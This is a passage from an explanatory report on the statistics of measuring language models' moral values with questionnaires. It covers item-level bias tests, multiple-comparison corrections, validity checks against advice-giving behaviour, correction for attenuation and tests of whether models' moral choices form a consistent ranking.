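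Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data and reports two predictions that failed. But the author controlled the record of the plan, which became public only after data collection, so outsiders can't verify the record's date.

### Mapping which items favour which models

With hundreds of models, researchers can look for patterns in the interaction without deciding in advance which items are sound. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a latent space item response model, which places models and items on a map:

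$$\text{logit}\,p_{mi} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here θ is the general performance of model *m*, β is the easiness of item *i*, and the last term is the distance between their positions *z* and *w*. A model does better on nearby items than its general performance would predict. Luo and colleagues fitted the map to the right and wrong answers of 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, none of which tested moral views.

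Items with the same correct answer often lay close together. In one set of 250 yes/no puzzles, a model called BgGPT solved all 122 whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning was probably a preference for one word. Moral dilemmas on a map could cluster by answer in the same way.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much such answer preferences contributed to each model's score. A small Phi-3 model and a DeepSeek model had almost the same number of correct answers, 3,253 and 3,239. Without that estimated contribution, the Phi-3 model fell from rank 396 to 814, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344 to 97.

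These new ranks are not necessarily better. In a separate evaluation of 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared the ranks with those from a method that used no option labels. Estimating and excluding label preferences reduced the rank correlation between the two methods from 0.98 to 0.88. An interaction that looks like an artefact may therefore contain real differences in ability, and removing it can make a comparison worse. Moral items have no correct answers, so it would be even harder to check whether artefacts had been separated from real differences.

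### Few models, many tests and fixed answers

With only two models, many calls can make a single gap look certain. In the five-item example, 100 calls per model and item would give the DIF of 1.5 a standard error of about 0.35, making it clearly significant. But if all the calls used one prompt, the DIF might be specific to that wording. If the DIF varied between prompt variants with a standard deviation of 1, including that variation would raise the standard error to about 1.06, and the DIF would no longer be significant.

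Testing every item also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, the 36 items of the MFQ-2 would give about two false alarms for a pair of models even if no item had DIF. Ten models form 45 pairs, so there would be about 81 false alarms in 1,620 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dhar and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

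$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *q* is the acceptable share, then flags the first *k* items. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.045 and 0.2 and *q* = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags three items, compared with four if each test used the 5% level.

Sunkavalli's audit shows why such corrections matter. Adjusting the scores for severity appeared to reverse the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of models in a ranking by agreement with human markers. With that many pairs to compare, a reversal would have had to exceed 0.107 on the measure of agreement to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest was 0.029.

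When a model gives the same answer to an item in every call, its estimated log-odds are infinite, so the gap between models has no finite estimate. A common remedy adds half an answer to each count. For a model that endorses an item in all 100 calls, this gives ln(100.5/0.5) ≈ 5.3. With ten calls it gives 3.0, and with 1,000 it gives 7.6, so the apparent DIF depends on how many calls the researcher made. Rating scales or a higher temperature can restore some variation. Otherwise, it is better to report a bound. After 100 endorsements in 100 calls, the probability of endorsement is at least 97% with 95% confidence, which corresponds to log-odds of at least 3.5. If the other model's log-odds are 1.0, the gap on that item is at least about 2.5.

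## Checking questionnaire scores against other behaviour

A moral questionnaire can give stable scores, have a clean factor structure and contain no faulty items, and still fail to measure a moral disposition, because these checks only compare answers with other answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to describe itself as respectful of authority. The model will agree with authority items under any wording. Versions that received more of this training will agree more strongly with all of these items, so the items will form a factor. If the training affected only how the model describes itself, the model may still advise users to ignore their managers.

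### Convergent, discriminant and ecological validity

A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same construct or of theoretically related constructs. It has discriminant validity if it correlates only weakly with measures of unrelated constructs. An authority score that mostly tracked the length of a model's answers would lack discriminant validity. Ecological validity is agreement between the score and behaviour in realistic settings, such as giving advice to users.

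When the unit of analysis is the model, each of these tests uses one pair of numbers per model. A researcher with 17 models correlates 17 authority scores with 17 other scores. More calls to the same models make each score more precise, but the sample size is still 17.

Two questionnaires can also correlate just because they share a response format. To rule this out, researchers can check that measures of the same construct in different formats correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs in the same format.

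### Correlations between tests in 17 models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the MFQ-30, a 22-item sexism inventory and an eight-item racism scale. They first checked reliability by changing the prompt in three ways and counting how many answers stayed exactly the same. For the MFQ-30, their results give these averages over the 17 models.

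| Change | Unchanged answers, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Items rephrased | 63% | 41% and 85% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 58% | 40% and 72% |
| "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 88% | 61% and 97% |

Jung and colleagues consider the first result acceptable because most models were about as consistent as 144 people who answered both versions. This standard is lenient, since a model failed only if it would have been an outlier among those people. The researchers consider the second result poor because reversing the options doesn't change the question. But some of the changed answers are sampling noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67% of its answers after the change in punctuation and 62% after the reversal, so the reversal itself may have had little effect on that model.

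The correlations between tests had the signs that theory and studies of people predict. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47. Concern for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues take this to confirm convergent validity.

Seventeen models are too few to confirm it. To get an approximate interval for a correlation *r*, statisticians transform it to a scale on which its standard error depends only on the number of models *N*:

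$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

For *r* = 0.47, *z* is 0.51 and the standard error is 1/√14 ≈ 0.27, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.01 to 1.03. This converts to an interval of −0.01 to 0.78 for the correlation, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one. The intervals for the other two correlations also include zero. With the same correlation of 0.47, it would take about 230 models to narrow the interval to 0.36 to 0.56.

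These intervals are also too narrow, because the models come from only five families and one of them, Centaur, is a fine-tuned Llama. Even a well-established correlation could instead result from training models to reject offensive statements. A model trained this way would score low on both sexism and racism, however it behaves when it isn't shown such statements.

### Questionnaire scores and advice to users

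To test ecological validity, Jung and colleagues asked 16 of the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, with 37 to 60 for each moral foundation. In one dilemma, a user asks whether to tell colleagues about an event from which the boss has excluded them. GPT-4o classified whether each reply recommended a particular action, and a model's score for each foundation was the share of its advice that favoured that foundation. For each of the five foundations, the correlation across models between MFQ scores and advice scores was negative or weakly positive.

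This is a reason not to treat MFQ scores as predictions of advice, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. With 16 models, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.50. The advice scores were also close together. For purity, all but one model scored between 0.45 and 0.57, a range of about five dilemmas out of 44. If two models give different advice on 11 dilemmas, and each difference is equally likely to go either way, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √11 ≈ 3.3 dilemmas. A different set of 44 dilemmas could therefore easily change the order of the models.

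The advice scores may not measure the foundations well either. In one purity dilemma, a family friend refuses to shower regularly, and advice to confront her counts as support for purity. A model could give that advice for other reasons, such as honesty or the practical problem of the smell.

In the other two tests, models with lower racism scores tended to favour white users over Black users by a larger margin when recommending better-off neighbourhoods. This margin was almost zero for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, and in the Qwen 2.5 family it rose with every increase in size. A model needs information about which neighbourhoods are better off to steer users towards them. The negative correlation between racism scores and this margin may therefore arise partly because larger models have learned more about American cities and also reject racist statements more consistently.

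### A questionnaire written for language models

A questionnaire might fail to predict behaviour because it asks about human traits that models don't have. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this explanation with 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The items cover general conduct rather than morality. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

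The answers to the 240 direct statements gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each factor's scores were almost identical in the two halves of the runs and had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but a confirmatory factor model fitted poorly.

The models then replied to 20 everyday requests, five times each, and 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies on the same five qualities. Models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. People's ratings did contain information about the models, because they correlated at 0.51 on average with ratings by three language models acting as judges.

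Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's, so relying on the judges alone would have been misleading for this factor. The difference is just significant (p = 0.042) without correction for testing several factors, so it needs replication. Still, researchers who check a moral questionnaire against behaviour scored only by a language model should have people score a sample too.

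### Correction for attenuation

Behaviour in a task also depends on the prompt, the format and the choice of situations. A low correlation with questionnaire scores may therefore mean that one or both measures are unreliable. If *r_xy* is the observed correlation and *r_xx* and *r_yy* are the reliabilities of the two measures, the correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error:

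$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Reliability here, like a generalizability coefficient, describes how well a measure orders the models. In the study of 25 models, self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings, which had a reliability of 0.31. The questionnaire's reliability across runs was close to 1, so correcting for unreliability gives a correlation of 0.40/√0.31 ≈ 0.72. The published value is 0.71, and the difference comes from rounding in the inputs used here.

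| Factor | Correlation with people's ratings | Reliability of the ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Unreliable ratings could hide a strong relationship for verbosity, but they can't explain the result for guardedness. The interval for its observed correlation has an upper limit of 0.16, and dividing by √0.62 to correct for unreliability raises this limit only to 0.20.

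The correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. The interval for verbosity was −0.18 to 0.70 before the correction. Dividing both ends by √0.31 gives −0.32 to 1.26, although no correlation can exceed 1, and this leaves out the uncertainty in the reliability. A corrected value of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence of a strong relationship. It is also an estimate of the correlation that perfect measures would have, and the correlation available for predicting the actual ratings from the actual scores is still 0.40.

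The result depends on which errors the reliability coefficient includes. The questionnaire looked almost perfectly reliable when models answered the same items again in the same format. The study also included 60 scenario items, in which a model chooses among four replies. When scenario items and direct statements targeted the same quality, they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. If reliability has to cover both formats, it is about zero, and the formula can't give a meaningful answer.

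The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This assumption fails when the models' tendency to give approved answers affects both questionnaires. That tendency raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further.

The objection about unreliability partly applies to Jung and colleagues' results. If the MFQ had a reliability of 0.6 and the advice scores 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.3 ≈ 0.27, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 16 models. But random error doesn't produce strong negative correlations, so those need another explanation, such as the models' knowledge of neighbourhoods.

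### Items that change their meaning

Another way to check what a score measures is to change the meaning of an item and see whether the rating changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios while keeping most of the words the same. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both versions. These are the average ratings for three of the scenarios.

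| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points. It changed the models' ratings by 0.42 (GPT-4o-mini), 0.75 (GPT-3.5), 1.18 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 1.25 (Centaur). Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

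The original ratings could not show whether the items measured the same thing in people and in models. A person who thinks about justice and a model that reacts to familiar phrases about freeing prisoners can both rate the campaign highly, and only the reworded item distinguishes them. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini and Llama also correlated at 0.99 on the original scenarios but at 0.80 on the reworded ones, so two models can agree on standard items while responding to different features of them.

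A model that ignores all small edits, including those that change the meaning, would get the best result on a robustness test that uses only paraphrases.

Some of the reworded scenarios are absurd, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. The instructions said that odd wording was not an error, but models may still have treated it as one and rated the more likely sentence instead. People also disagreed widely about the reworded versions, so an average near zero often reflects opposite opinions cancelling out. For Llama and Centaur, the correlation between ratings of the original and reworded versions did not differ significantly from the human correlation, although separate regression lines for people and each of these models fitted better than a shared one. All four models are old, and current models may notice such changes more often.

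### Whether choices form a ranking

Researchers often describe a model as ranking care above loyalty, which implies that its choices are consistent with some ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests this for five models with reasoning switched off, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The wrongful acts used in the test represent seven principles, which form 21 pairs. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation give 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

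A ranking requires transitivity. If a model judges disloyalty worse than desecration and desecration worse than injury, it must judge disloyalty worse than injury. The researchers read the probability of each choice from the model's output and applied three criteria:

- A set fits a weak ranking if some order of the principles agrees with every pair at a probability of at least 0.5. This was true of 36 of the 60 sets.
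- It fits a decisive ranking if the probability is at least 0.9 for every pair, as in eight sets.
- It fits a mixture if the model could be drawing a ranking at random for each choice, as in 13 sets.

A set of choices can fit a weak ranking without fitting a mixture of rankings. For example, a model might always choose *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, but choose *x* over *z* only half the time. No mixture fits these choices, because every ranking in it would have to place *x* above *z*.

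A weak ranking appeared in 36 of 60 sets, far more than chance would produce. Seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, but there are 2²¹ ≈ 2.1 million ways to decide 21 pairs, so coin tosses would produce a ranking in only 0.24% of sets. But a preference for one position can also produce a ranking. If the principles always appear in the same order across pairs, a model that always picks the first act will rank them in that order, and reversing the presentation will reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened in one of Grok's sets. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or which choices violated it, in 26 of 30 cases.

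When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of their individual sets. The researchers call it an artefact of averaging. That description is fair if someone uses the ranking to predict a particular choice, but averaging the two orders of presentation is also a sensible way to remove a position effect. Averaging the two orders within each level of severity would be better because it avoids combining different scenes.

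People rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so the average ranking may reflect the severity of the scenes instead of how the models rank the principles. The researchers also did not check whether the models read each scene as a violation of the intended principle.

### Keeping ratings, choices and free answers apart

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) propose reporting different kinds of evidence separately until data justify combining them. Their scheme has four layers: a 40-item values questionnaire, ratings of single responses to a situation, forced choices between those responses, and free answers. They applied it to 35 configurations of open-weight models and 5,144 situations from four datasets. The last three layers use the same situations, so a researcher can check whether a model chooses the response it rated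 higher.

Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers for this comparison, and in all of them the ratings predicted the choices better than chance. In the median configuration, the choice agreed with the rating about 73% of the time, counting each tied rating as half an agreement. Ten configurations also met stricter requirements on coverage, significance and consistency across datasets.

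The link between the questionnaire and free answers was much weaker. Chetvergov and colleagues compared how the questionnaire and the free answers ranked ten values, such as security, benevolence and power, and found a correlation of 0.04 in the 14 configurations with usable data. The low correlation may partly come from how the free answers were scored. One automatic method found no values in almost half the texts, while another found several in nearly all of them.

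When forced to choose between their own earlier free answer and a prewritten one, all 17 configurations eligible for the test usually chose their own. A model can therefore be consistent between writing and choosing even when the value labels differ, though a preference for its own writing style would produce the same result. Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations eligible for the order test, so forced choices need to be presented in both orders before they can serve as a standard for the questionnaire.

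These tests compare answers within one model, and they leave open whether a gap between two models' scores predicts a gap in their behaviour.

### Scores that predict behaviour in only one family

Validity can itself differ between models. Suppose *s* is a model's authority score, *y* is the percentage of dilemmas in which it advises deferring to authority, and *g* is 0 for models in family A and 1 for those in family B. A regression across models can then include an interaction between score and family:

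$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 g + \beta_3 s g + \varepsilon$$

In this invented example, the score predicts advice in family A only.

| Authority score | Deferential advice, family A | Deferential advice, family B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |

Here β₁ is 10 and β₃ is −10. A two-point gap between models in family A corresponds to a difference of 20 percentage points in advice, while the same gap in family B corresponds to none. This could happen if B's developer trained its models specifically on how to answer questions about themselves. A regression without the interaction would give a slope of 5, which is wrong for both families.

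If β₃ were zero and β₂ were not, the score would predict differences equally well within each family, but models from different families with the same score would still behave differently. Score comparisons would then be informative within a family but could be misleading across families.

Detecting such a difference takes many models. With ten models per family and correlations of 0.6 in A and 0 in B, the difference on the transformed scale is 0.69, with a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/7) ≈ 0.53, so the difference is not significant. Detecting it with 80% probability would require about 36 independent models in each family, which is more than any of these studies had in total.

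Chetvergov and colleagues avoided this shortage by studying each model's ratings and choices across many situations, but that only works for questions about consistency within a model. Their results don't establish that validity differs between models. The seven configurations that missed the stricter requirements also had positive effects, and some may have missed them because too few of their answers were usable. To claim that validity differs, a researcher would have to test the difference between two models' effects directly, using situations for which both gave usable answers.
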